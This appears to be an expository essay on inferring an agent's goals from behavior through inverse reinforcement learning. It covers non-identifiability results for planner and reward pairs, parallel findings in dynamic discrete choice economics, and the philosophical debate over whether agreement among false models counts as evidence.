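# Robustness of inferred goals across assumed models of an agent's rationality

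## Inferring a goal from behavior, and what agreement between models means

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. In machine learning, the main tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function from records of behavior. A reward function scores outcomes or actions by how much the agent wants them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and the algorithm searches for behavior that earns a high score. Economists developed a parallel method called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields converged on similar mathematics from separate origins.

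Inferring an agent's goal helps predict its behavior when circumstances change; if they stay the same, copying past behavior is enough. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and then computed how the car market would respond to other tax rates. Inferring goals also works at a very large scale. Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes they recommended using it were 16 to 24% better by their measure.

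Behavior depends on both an agent's goal and how the agent pursues it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who assumes that people do what they most want will conclude that this person wants to smoke, while one who allows for temptation may conclude the opposite. So every inferred goal rests on an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions, and nobody has one that is exactly right. Sometimes several different assumptions still lead to the same inferred goal. The dispute over how much this agreement is worth is older than IRL.

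### Reward, policy and planner

IRL usually describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ (a number below 1) that shrinks the value of a reward for every step the agent must wait. A policy π determines what the agent does in each state. Behavior alone can reveal at most the policy, because an observer who knows the whole policy can already predict every action.

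A rationality model connects the two. It is an assumed rule that says which policy an agent with a given goal would follow, mistakes included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it a planner and write it as a function p that takes in a reward function and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

The observer sees π, or a sample of the actions it produces, and wants to infer R. But p is also unknown, so there is one equation with two unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair (p, R) compatible with a policy when p(R) equals that policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function R, some planner p makes (p, R) compatible with the policy. The observer therefore has to restrict p to learn anything about R, and every goal attribution has the form "if the agent plans like p, then it wants R."

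### The common rationality models

Most planners in use are variations on one equation. For a perfect planner, the value V of a state s satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over actions a of the expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that the action leads to. In words, the value of being somewhere is the reward for the best next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, built a catalogue of human biases by altering this equation one part at a time. The models that come up most often are these:

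- The optimal agent solves the equation as it stands and always takes an action of highest value.
- The Boltzmann agent takes better actions more often, but not always. It picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the discounted reward to expect after a. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal agent.
- The short-sighted (or myopic) agent counts rewards only within the next h steps and gives no weight to anything later. With h = 1 it cares about the next reward alone. A softer version keeps the whole future but discounts it more steeply.
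- The hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). This weight falls fast at first and slowly afterwards, so preferences can flip as time passes. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Chan and colleagues also include agents who overrate the chance of good outcomes, who overestimate their control over random events, or who feel losses more than gains. Even a full list of biases would leave some modeling choices open, such as how an agent with a given discount curve plans. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive hyperbolic discounter, who expects to keep valuing things as it does now, from a sophisticated one, who foresees that its preferences will change. In their example, the naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. The sophisticated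 agent has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

In practice, IRL algorithms use only a small part of this range. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most assume an optimal agent, a Boltzmann agent, or an agent that trades some reward for keeping its behavior as random as possible (the maximal causal entropy model). The last two are forms of noisy optimality, and data from real people differ observably from data simulated under these standard assumptions. Skalse and Abate call this mismatch misspecification, and they expect better psychology and machine learning to reduce it but not, realistically, to eliminate it. An observer who assumes one of these models should therefore expect it to be false in some respect.

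### One choice, four models

A small example shows how much the assumption can matter. An agent stands one step from item X and three steps from item Y. It can have only one, and it takes X. Suppose just two goals are possible. Under goal GX, the agent values X at 2 and Y at 1. Under goal GY, it values X at 1 and Y at 2. An item's value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step needed to reach it, so X keeps 0.9 of its value and Y keeps 0.9³ = 0.729.

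Under GX, going for X is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and going for Y is worth 1 × 0.729 = 0.729. Under GY, going for X is worth 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and going for Y is worth 2 × 0.729 = 1.458. The optimal agent therefore goes for X under GX and Y under GY.

For a Boltzmann agent with β = 2, each value goes into the exponential. Under GX the probability of taking X is

exp(3.6) / [exp(3.6) + exp(1.458)] = 36.6 / (36.6 + 4.3) ≈ 0.89

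and under GY it is

exp(1.8) / [exp(1.8) + exp(2.916)] = 6.05 / (6.05 + 18.47) ≈ 0.25.

An agent that looks only one step ahead does not see Y, so it takes X, which has some value to it under either goal. The last agent works out the values correctly and then picks the worse option, which is Y under GX and X under GY.

| Rationality model | Probability of taking X under GX | Probability of taking X under GY | Goal favored when the agent takes X |
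|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | GX |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 0.89 | 0.25 | GX |
| Sees one step ahead | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Picks the worse option | 0 | 1 | GY |

Two of the models favor GX. If the agent is optimal, taking X rules out GY. If it is a Boltzmann agent, taking X is only 3.6 times as probable under GX as under GY. Under the one-step model, taking X doesn't change the probability of either goal, and under the worse-option model, it favors GY.

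The single observation gives no reason to exclude the last row, since an agent that wants Y and picks the worse option takes X just as surely as an optimal agent that wants X. (In their proofs, Armstrong and Mindermann use a closely related model, the anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.) Perhaps nobody picks the worse option in this way, but the reason to exclude the row has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the agent came about or how similar agents behave. The admissible set consists of the rationality models that an observer still considers possible, and whether the models agree depends on which ones the observer includes.

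Parameter values within a single family can matter as much as the choice of family. A hyperbolic discounter that chooses between the same two items once, at the start, takes X under GX for any k. Under GY it values X at 1/(1 + k) and Y at 2/(1 + 3k), so it takes X exactly when k is above 1. A mild discounter's choice of X therefore indicates GX, as the optimal agent's does, but a steep discounter takes X under both goals, so its choice doesn't distinguish them. The Boltzmann agent's choice also becomes less informative as β falls. At β = 0.1, it takes X with probability 0.53 under GX and 0.49 under GY.

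The inferred goal can change even when the assumed agent is not perverse. Evans and colleagues considered an agent who, over three outings, ate twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. Under a model with no time inconsistency, the inference is that the agent prefers donuts and the café visit was noise. When they allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that psychologists and economists have studied extensively in ordinary people, the inferred preference switched to the café, with a probability of 0.59 (±0.05). That is only modestly better than even, partly because the calculation still allowed for very noisy choice. The probability rose as they gave such noise a lower prior probability.

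### What agreement might show

Robustness analysis checks whether a result still holds when the assumptions behind it change. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) describes it as a search for predictions common to several independent models. The idea owes much of its fame to the population biologist Richard Levins, who faced a problem much like the IRL observer's. Every model he could write down and solve left out or distorted something about real populations, so any given result might have come from the distortions. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he proposed using several models to study one problem, each simplifying in a different way but sharing a biological assumption, and trusting the results on which they agree.

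Levins, however, was comparing theoretical models, whereas an IRL observer is interpreting data. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that considerations that support one notion of robustness need not support another. Among the notions Woodward separates is derivational robustness, which a result has when it follows from several models with different assumptions. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, adds that the models must share a core structure, called the common core, and differ only in their auxiliary assumptions. Woodward's notion of inferential robustness applies when an observer draws the same conclusion from one body of data under several auxiliary assumptions.

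The two-item example contains both kinds, and they are not equally robust. The optimal model, the Boltzmann model and the one-step model all predict that an agent with goal GX will probably choose X, so this prediction is derivationally robust across three of the four models. The inference from the choice of X back to goal GX holds under only two. The one-step model does not support it because it makes the same prediction for an agent with goal GY, so under that model the choice of X cannot help distinguish the two goals. Attributing a goal means inferring it from a choice, so the robustness of the prediction does not carry over to the attribution.

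Suppose an observer infers the same goal under many models of an agent's rationality, all of them false in some detail. Should this agreement make the observer more confident that the agent has that goal? Or does it show only that the inference does not depend on any one of the assumptions, leaving open whether the agent has the goal?

There are four main answers. The first is that agreement among models known to be false is no evidence for what they agree on. Orzack and Sober (1993) raised this objection to Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. The second, Weisberg's reply, is that agreement can support a result when the models share a core that produces it, because the result then depends on that core and not on the false details around it. The third, which is Bayesian, is that agreement raises the probability of the conclusion by an amount that an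 observer can calculate. That amount depends on how far the models count as separate pieces of evidence, which Bayesians have typically spelled out as probabilistic independence, as Harris (2025) notes in *Robustness Reexamined*. The fourth is that the observer should report only what every admissible model shares, without claiming that agreement adds support. In the example, the observer reaches a verdict for GX if the admissible set contains only the optimal agent and the Boltzmann agent with β = 2, but no verdict once the one-step agent is added.

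## Why behavior alone does not fix a goal

An observer can watch an agent closely and still not know what it wants. Some of this ambiguity makes no difference, and some disappears once the observer sees the agent in new surroundings. The rest comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. More observation may not reduce it, and behavior gives the observer little basis for choosing which models of rationality to consider.

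### Rescaled rewards and uninformative environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. Each environment is a Markov decision process without its reward function. The agent behaves optimally in every environment, and its reward depends only on the state it arrives in.

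Amin and Singh call the harmless ambiguity representational. Take any reward function R, multiply it by a positive number α and add a constant c to every state. An agent with the new reward behaves exactly as before in every environment, because c is a bonus it collects whatever it does and α only changes the units, as from dollars to cents. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states therefore describe the same goal as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Nothing else is harmless in this sense, since two reward functions lead to the same optimal behavior in all environments only if they coincide once rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (For a Boltzmann agent, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. An observer who doesn't know β can't recover the scale of the reward, but the ranking of the options is unaffected.)

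No number of experiments can rule out a constant reward function, because an agent that values all states equally may behave in any way, including exactly as the observed agent does. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by defining the task so that the observer only has to succeed when the agent has some preference.

They call the removable ambiguity experimental and illustrate it with a maze in which the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit the first maze. If the observer moves the walls, the agent's new routes show that it also values y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

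An observer who can design any environment can remove this ambiguity almost entirely. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. An optimal agent's choice shows which of the two is better. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so the candidates for best state halve each time, and the same method finds the worst state. At each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which shows how good the state is. With 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 to narrow down the values in between. Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control over a real agent's surroundings, and they also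 give a near-optimal way to choose from a limited set of environments.

More data from the same environment would not have helped. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the records has the same chance of choosing each action in both worlds, and the two chances add up to at most 1. The procedure is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the records are.

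Ambiguity of this removable sort remains even when the observer knows the planner exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers an agent whose choices follow a softened version of the Bellman equation, observed in one environment with known transition probabilities. Its behavior is the same under the reward r(s, a) and under

r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where Φ is any bounded function of the state. The added terms pay the agent for entering a state and charge it for leaving, and after discounting the payments cancel in expectation, apart from an amount fixed by where the agent started. This is potential shaping, and the two rewards are interchangeable only as long as the environment stays the same. As Rawat and Rust point out, they can predict different behavior once the transition probabilities change. The remedy is again a second environment. Rawat and Rust cite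 a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant.

### When the agent may be irrational

Amin and Singh's procedure treats each choice as a sign of what the agent prefers. If the agent in fact always picks the worst option by its own reward, the procedure infers the opposite of its true preference from every comparison and every gamble. It still finishes after the same number of environments and returns a reward with the same precision, but that reward is inverted, with the agent's favorite state at 0 and its least favorite at 1. The observer could not detect the error from the data.

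A new environment can resolve some of the ambiguity in the two-item choice, but not all of it. The agent took X, one step away, over Y, three steps away, which was uninformative if the agent sees only one step ahead. Suppose both items are now one step away and the agent takes X again. An agent that sees one step ahead can now compare the items, so its choice favors GX, the goal under which X is worth more. A hyperbolic discounter's choice also favors GX, for any k, because the delays are equal. But an agent that picks the worse option takes X only under GY, and its choices will suggest the wrong goal wherever the observer puts the items.

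Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a separate kind of non-identifiability, one that observing the agent in many tasks need not resolve. An observer can always treat several environments as one big environment whose state includes the name of the current one. The policy for the big environment covers everything the agent would do in any of them, but the planner and reward that produced it are still unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume the observer knows the policy completely from the start, so further observation adds nothing. The first half of their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The second half is that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

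To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. For the second half, any planner that can produce π returns it for some reward function, and that function is the required R.

Behavior can rule out a model of rationality, or planner, only if no goal would lead that planner to the behavior. It can never rule out the optimal planner, because any policy π is optimal for an agent rewarded for doing exactly what π prescribes. So the departures from optimality that psychologists report count as departures only given some prior view of what people want.

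Acting on a wrongly inferred goal can also lead to high regret, which is how much less value a policy achieves than the best policy would have. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy the observer follows on the agent's behalf, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

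The bound comes from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap, G, between its best and worst policies. The best policy under −R is the worst under R, so any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to G, and at least one of them is G/2 or more. By the first theorem, behavior rules out neither R nor −R, so it can't rule out a regret of at least G/2. For example, suppose an observer must choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth −1 without knowing which is which. Committing to one risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 1, and no strategy guarantees less.

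### Simplicity does not pick out the goal

Results like these are often less worrying than they look, because they give every hypothesis equal standing, however contrived. The usual remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question, and argue that the remedy fails here. They begin with three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy π and that hardly anyone would accept as an account of a person:

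- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The agent wants nothing and simply does what π prescribes.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. The agent wants, at each moment, to do the very thing it does.
- The anti-greedy planner, with a reward of −1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. The agent always does what it likes least.

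A smoker who wishes to quit can be modeled as having no desires, as desiring each puff for its own sake, or as hating each puff and taking it for that reason. All three models fit everything the smoker does, including complaining about smoking.

The three degenerate pairs are nearly as short to describe as the policy π itself. No compatible pair can be much shorter than π, because a program that outputs p and R needs only one more instruction, which applies p to R, to output π. Conversely, a program that outputs π needs only a few more lines to output any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, those lines wrap π in a function that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, they add a loop that searches for the highest-scoring action and a rule that scores actions by whether they match π. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the shortest compatible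 pairs, whatever the agent is really like. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if such conversions lengthen a description by at most c. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c longer than the shortest compatible pair.

They then define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

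−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

and the pair (−p, −R) fits the policy whenever (p, R) does. Getting from one to the other takes two changes of sign, so their lengths differ by at most c. This is more troubling than the degenerate pairs, which an observer can dismiss on sight. Whatever account of a person seems most sensible, there is another of about the same length on which the person wants the exact opposite and goes about getting it perversely.

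"About the same length" still allows a small difference, and under the standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If negation added 5 bits, the sensible pair would be 32 times as probable as the perverse one. But which pair is longer depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in search for the lowest score instead of the highest, the perverse pair may well be shorter.

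The first theorem and the compatibility of the three pairs are proved outright. The claims about length are proved only for languages that are c-reasonable for a suitably small c, and there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, one could invent a language that encodes the intended pair as the single character "0" and makes every other pair enormously long. They offer only qualitative support for Conjecture 9, that the pair people would recognize as a reasonable account of a human being is not among the shortest. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity would favor wrong pairs over the right one.

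Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by arguing that human irrationality is intricate and that people disagree about what it consists of. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to specify how large this anchoring effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle of rational choice, they got conflicting answers, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have tried and failed for a very long time to find a simple way to separate people's goals from their mistakes.

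All this makes it plausible that the reasonable pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest description of the person's behavior. Behavior is complex too, so that description may also be long. If people do act by planning toward something, the shortest program for their behavior might use the reasonable pair's planner and reward. Each degenerate pair would then contain the reasonable pair inside its copy of π and would be slightly longer.

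Armstrong and Mindermann have a partial answer. A reasonable pair also determines how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation, and this varies in complicated ways. In the degenerate pairs the shortfall is constant, so describing it adds almost no length. Describing a reasonable pair therefore takes extra length, unless some short program can compute the person's shortfall from their behavior. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence for the conjecture but leaves it open. The problem for goal attribution doesn't depend on the conjecture, since the sign-reversed pair is enough to create it.

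There is also a worry that the argument proves too much. A physicist could likewise explain all of history with a blank initial state and a single "law" that lists every event, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The difference, such as it is, lies in what the explanation is for. According to the essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, the purpose of attributing preferences in this context is to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy it, and not to predict them better. Every compatible pair predicts the same behavior, so success at prediction can't favor one over another. (Physicists do also ask what would have happened from other starting conditions, and for that they need a sensible split between laws and conditions. The contrast is one of degree.)

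### No goal is robust across all rationality models

The two-item choice has only four possible deterministic planners, because a planner assigns one of two items to each of two goals. A planner can take the item the agent values more, take the item it values less, always take X, or always take Y. If the agent takes X, only the last is ruled out. Of the other three, the first implies GX, the second implies GY, and the third fits both, so neither goal has a majority.

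The tie is no accident of the example. For every planner under which the behavior fits the goal R, its negative is a planner under which the same behavior fits −R, so a count over all planners can never favor a goal over its opposite. Giving the planners probabilities doesn't help by itself. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formulation, the probability of the policy given a goal is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

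summed over planners p, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p). If P(p) gives each planner the same weight as its negative, π is exactly as probable under R as under −R. Unanimity is more fragile still. Admit just the indifferent planner, and every reward function fits.

If an observer infers the same goal under every model of rationality they have tried, they must have left some models out. Everyone has to accept this, however much they think agreement between models is worth. The inference is only as secure as the observer's reason for excluding those models, and the agent's behavior cannot provide that reason.

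### What can narrow the admissible set

Several other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Penalizing running time could count against the greedy pair, which is short but slow to run because it calls the policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann checked two measures that include this penalty, and the indifferent planner with zero reward does as well on them as before. The other two pairs do too, if planners may take the reward function's source code as input. Counting only the length of the planner, or only that of the reward, makes matters worse, since each degenerate pair keeps one of the two trivially short. Requiring both to be of similar length would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow hybrids that treat some states like one degenerate pair and the rest like another.

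Armstrong and Mindermann instead recommend normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no amount of observation could yield. One example would be "People do not reliably choose what they value less", which removes the planner that favored GY from the two-item example. They argue that people must already rely on such assumptions. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often match. Observed behavior and simplicity alone could not produce this agreement, so people must also share some normative assumptions. Asking people directly doesn't give a single standard either, because their reports of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions.

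Agreement across planners is easy to get under strong normative assumptions, such as noisy optimality, because they leave few planners in the set. Weak assumptions leave many, so agreement is harder to get but depends less on any one view of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that some minimal set of assumptions, together with enough data, would suffice, but they don't claim to have found one.

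The theorems also concern only behavior, and an observer may know more than that. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one improbable hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want money and be going by the odds, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and be going by his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, and her call fits both. An observer who knew her decision procedure could tell which goal she has. She wants money if the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, and she wants Bob if it estimates the chance from his manner and calls when it is below one half.

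This evidence also needs interpretation. It helps only if the part of the procedure labeled "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning. Establishing what internal states represent is an old and difficult problem for both brains and AI systems, even though the internals of AI systems can be inspected. Watching Alice when she already knew Bob's cards would also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that anyone who infers a person's motives from such cases is already making a great many normative assumptions.

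Another source of evidence is behavior on tasks where the observer already knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats the underdetermination of planner and reward as a persistent obstacle and proposes collecting such behavior to learn how rewards and actions are connected. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related theorem by Richens and Everitt that, in the ideal case, an observer who knows an agent's utility function can work out the agent's causal model of its surroundings from its choices. But applying a planner inferred from tasks with known rewards to tasks with unknown rewards assumes that the agent plans the same way on both.

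### The parallel result in economics

Economists had earlier found a similar problem with agents who are not perverse. In a dynamic discrete choice model, behavior depends on what people want, what they believe about the consequences of their actions, and how heavily they discount the future. By Rawat and Rust's count, a model with |S| states and |A| actions has 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, but the policy gives only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 211 unknowns and the policy gives 10 numbers.

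Rawat and Rust give an example much like the greedy pair. Suppose people choose as Boltzmann agents with β = 1, and let the reward for each action in a state be the logarithm of the probability that they take it there. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the softened Bellman equation gives every state a value of log 1, which is zero. The future then has no influence on choice, and the model reproduces the observed behavior perfectly. But these rewards generally differ from the true ones and can give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

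Discounting has the same problem. Suppose a Boltzmann agent chooses X, one step away, and Y, three steps away, equally often. Their discounted values must then be equal, so the agent values Y at 1.23 times X if the discount factor γ is 0.9, and at 4 times X if γ is 0.5. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) sets out the general result, which goes back to Rust and to Magnac and Thesmar, that for any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some payoffs account for the observed choices exactly. Researchers usually respond by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95.

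Researchers also commonly assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations) and that one "anchor" action in every state has a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction readers in which the anchor was to stop reading, with an assumed payoff of zero. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the choices perfectly.

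An exclusion restriction assumes that some change affects people's future payoffs but not their current ones. For example, households deciding whether to buy green technology may respond now to a regulation that only changes their later expenses. Many researchers have taken such responses to reveal the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction in general narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to a single value. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead identifies the discount factor by restricting the shape of the payoff function.

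A version of this works in the two-item choice if moving Y changes only how long the agent must wait for it. It uses the log-odds of choosing Y at distances of 3, 2 and 1 steps. For a Boltzmann agent with exponential discounting, the increase in log-odds from 3 steps to 2, divided by the increase from 2 steps to 1, equals γ. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives a ratio of 0.5, so these three distances don't distinguish it from an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5. Adding a distance of 4 steps distinguishes them, because the increase from 4 steps to 3, divided by the increase from 3 to 2, is 0.6 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.5 for the exponential one.

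Abbring and Daljord also show that exclusion restrictions are testable. A dynamic discrete choice model can fit any pattern of choices without them, but they rule out some patterns, so a researcher who observes one of those patterns knows that an assumption has failed. An observer may therefore be able to refute an assumption with behavior even when they cannot derive it from behavior, and can use data to narrow an admissible set that is already limited. Those prior limits must include limits on the noise in people's choices. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that when the unobserved influences on choice may have almost any distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data again.

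## The case against support: agreement among false models is not evidence

An observer can't determine from behavior alone which rationality models to include. But suppose the observer has chosen a set, and every model in it leads to the same goal. Sceptics hold that this agreement is no evidence that the agent has that goal. They developed their arguments against Levins's method in population biology, so the arguments need some adjustment before they apply to goals.

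### What follows when models agree

Orzack and Sober treated Levins's method as a question of logic. A scientist has several models, and each of them implies a result R. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, restates their analysis as three cases, which differ in what the scientist knows about the models:

- The scientist knows that at least one model is true. R is then true, because a true model implies it.
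- The scientist knows that every model is false. The agreement then does not make R true.
- The scientist does not know whether any model is true. R is then unproven.

Agreement among models is useful to someone who knows that one of them is true but not which one. If a traveler knows that one of three maps is accurate, and all three show the station north of the river, they can walk north without finding out which map to trust.

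Agreement among false models does not guarantee that their shared conclusion is true. Suppose Ana is twelve. The claims that she is forty, that she is fifty and that she is sixty are all false, and each implies that she is old enough to vote, which she isn't. If she were thirty-five, the same three claims would still be false and would still imply that she is old enough to vote, but that conclusion would be true.

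Weisberg points out that the all-false case is the relevant one, since the models scientists compare in this way are all idealized. He accepts that the argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models and arbitrary consequences. But he and Levins both reply that these models are not an arbitrary set, because they share a part that may be true.

The argument has a gap even without that reply. In Levins's summary, Orzack and Sober claim only that agreement among false models does not make R true. Weisberg attributes to them the stronger claim that it provides no evidence for R. The weaker claim does not imply the stronger one, because evidence can fall short of proof, as dark clouds do for rain. To reach the stronger claim, a sceptic has to show that the models would be just as likely to agree on R if R were false. That is obvious for the claims about Ana's age, but it takes more argument for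 scientific models.

### Evidence without observation

Levins wrote that nobody could assert a certain non-robust theorem as a biological fact. Orzack and Sober took him to mean that robustness can be evidence for a statement, independent of any observation that supports it, and they objected that this would be a nonempirical form of confirmation.

The objection is strong because scientists find out whether several models imply R by doing mathematics, not by observing fish. The calculation comes out the same whether or not real fish populations behave as R describes, so it is hard to see how its result could be evidence that they do. Levins denied that he was offering a way to reach the truth without observation, since modelers use observations when they choose their assumptions and again when they test their predictions.

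Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), later defenders of robustness analysis, agree in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* that a modeling exercise with no new data cannot be empirical confirmation, and they compare the contrary view to divination. They also agree that the fact that a set of false beliefs implies a proposition is no reason to believe it. They defend the narrower claim that modelers, who reason from causal assumptions they already have some grounds for, become justifiably more confident in a conclusion when they find that it depends less on the assumptions they know to be faulty.

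Orzack and Sober also asked what Levins meant by "independent" in his summary of the method, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He can't have meant logically independent, because competing models often contradict one another. For example, the number of prey each predator catches can't both rise in proportion to the number of prey and level off as the predators fill up. Nor can he have meant that the models are unrelated, because he wanted them to share a biological assumption.

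Kuorikoski and colleagues define independence in terms of the models' errors. Their example, from geographical economics, is the result that firms cluster when large-scale production is cheap, market power is strong and transport costs are low. The result follows whether modelers assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance or that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg under tow. Both assumptions are false, but they count as independent if modelers have no prior reason to think that they distort the result in the same way.

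### Why models are not like scales

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, traces the appeal of robustness to a false analogy with measuring instruments. Suppose a person steps on several scales from different manufacturers and they all show 300 pounds. Any one of them might be faulty, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all faulty in a way that gave the same wrong number. If the person really weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because the weight caused every reading.

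Nothing comparable connects the truth of R to a set of models. A model yields R because its equations imply R. If several models with different false assumptions all yield R, their agreement may well be surprising, but Harris argues that it is just as surprising if R is true. The truth of R would remove the surprise only if these models had to get R right for some reason, and a modeler has to supply that reason case by case.

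In 1991 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whom Harris lists among the earlier sceptics, sharply distinguished agreement across experiments from agreement across models. Physicists, for example, have thirteen distinct ways of measuring Avogadro's number, which relates quantities of a substance to numbers of molecules, and each involves new observations of the world.

Harris also argues that the claim that robustness analysis shows R to "depend on" the models' shared assumptions is ambiguous. The analysis may show that R depends on them within the models, but whether R depends on them in the world is a separate question. A modeler who infers the second kind of dependence from the first without comment has assumed the point at issue.

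A defender might drop the analogy and argue from probability instead. On Harris's reconstruction, Kuorikoski and colleagues need the models' results to be independent of each other both given that R is true and given that R is false. Scales meet this condition, because if a doctor already knows that a patient weighs 200 pounds, seeing one scale show 200 gives the doctor no new reason to expect the same from the next. Models don't, because a biologist may know that R happens in nature without knowing which assumptions lead to it. Seeing one model yield R then gives the biologist a new reason to expect R from any other model with the same core.

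Harris then considers a more favorable version, which requires the results to be independent given that the shared core really produces R in nature. The biologist would then expect R from every model with that core, so one success would seem to add little. But the models usually share many of their simplifications too, so one model's success still affects what to expect from the rest. Even the results of two models with no simplifications in common can fail to be independent. If at most one of two rival simplifications is adequate, success with one is some reason to think it is the adequate one, and so to doubt the other.

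The formal result that Kuorikoski and colleagues cite, which Bovens and Hartmann proved for instruments, also requires unreliable instruments to err at random. Several scales that all add 20 pounds will agree closely, but their agreement is not evidence that the reading is correct.

These arguments defeat one way of calculating the value of agreement, but they don't show that the value is always zero, since partly redundant evidence can still count for something. The Bayesian replies address how much value remains when independence fails.

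*The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (Justus 2012) raises a related difficulty for climate models. One defense of robustness treats the models as varied evidence for their shared core. But each model assumes the core, so the fact that it implies the core doesn't confirm the core. And two models that contradict each other can't both be true, so it makes no sense to ask how probable the core is given both. Harris's remedy is to treat the models' results as the evidence instead, since two contradictory models can yield the same result.

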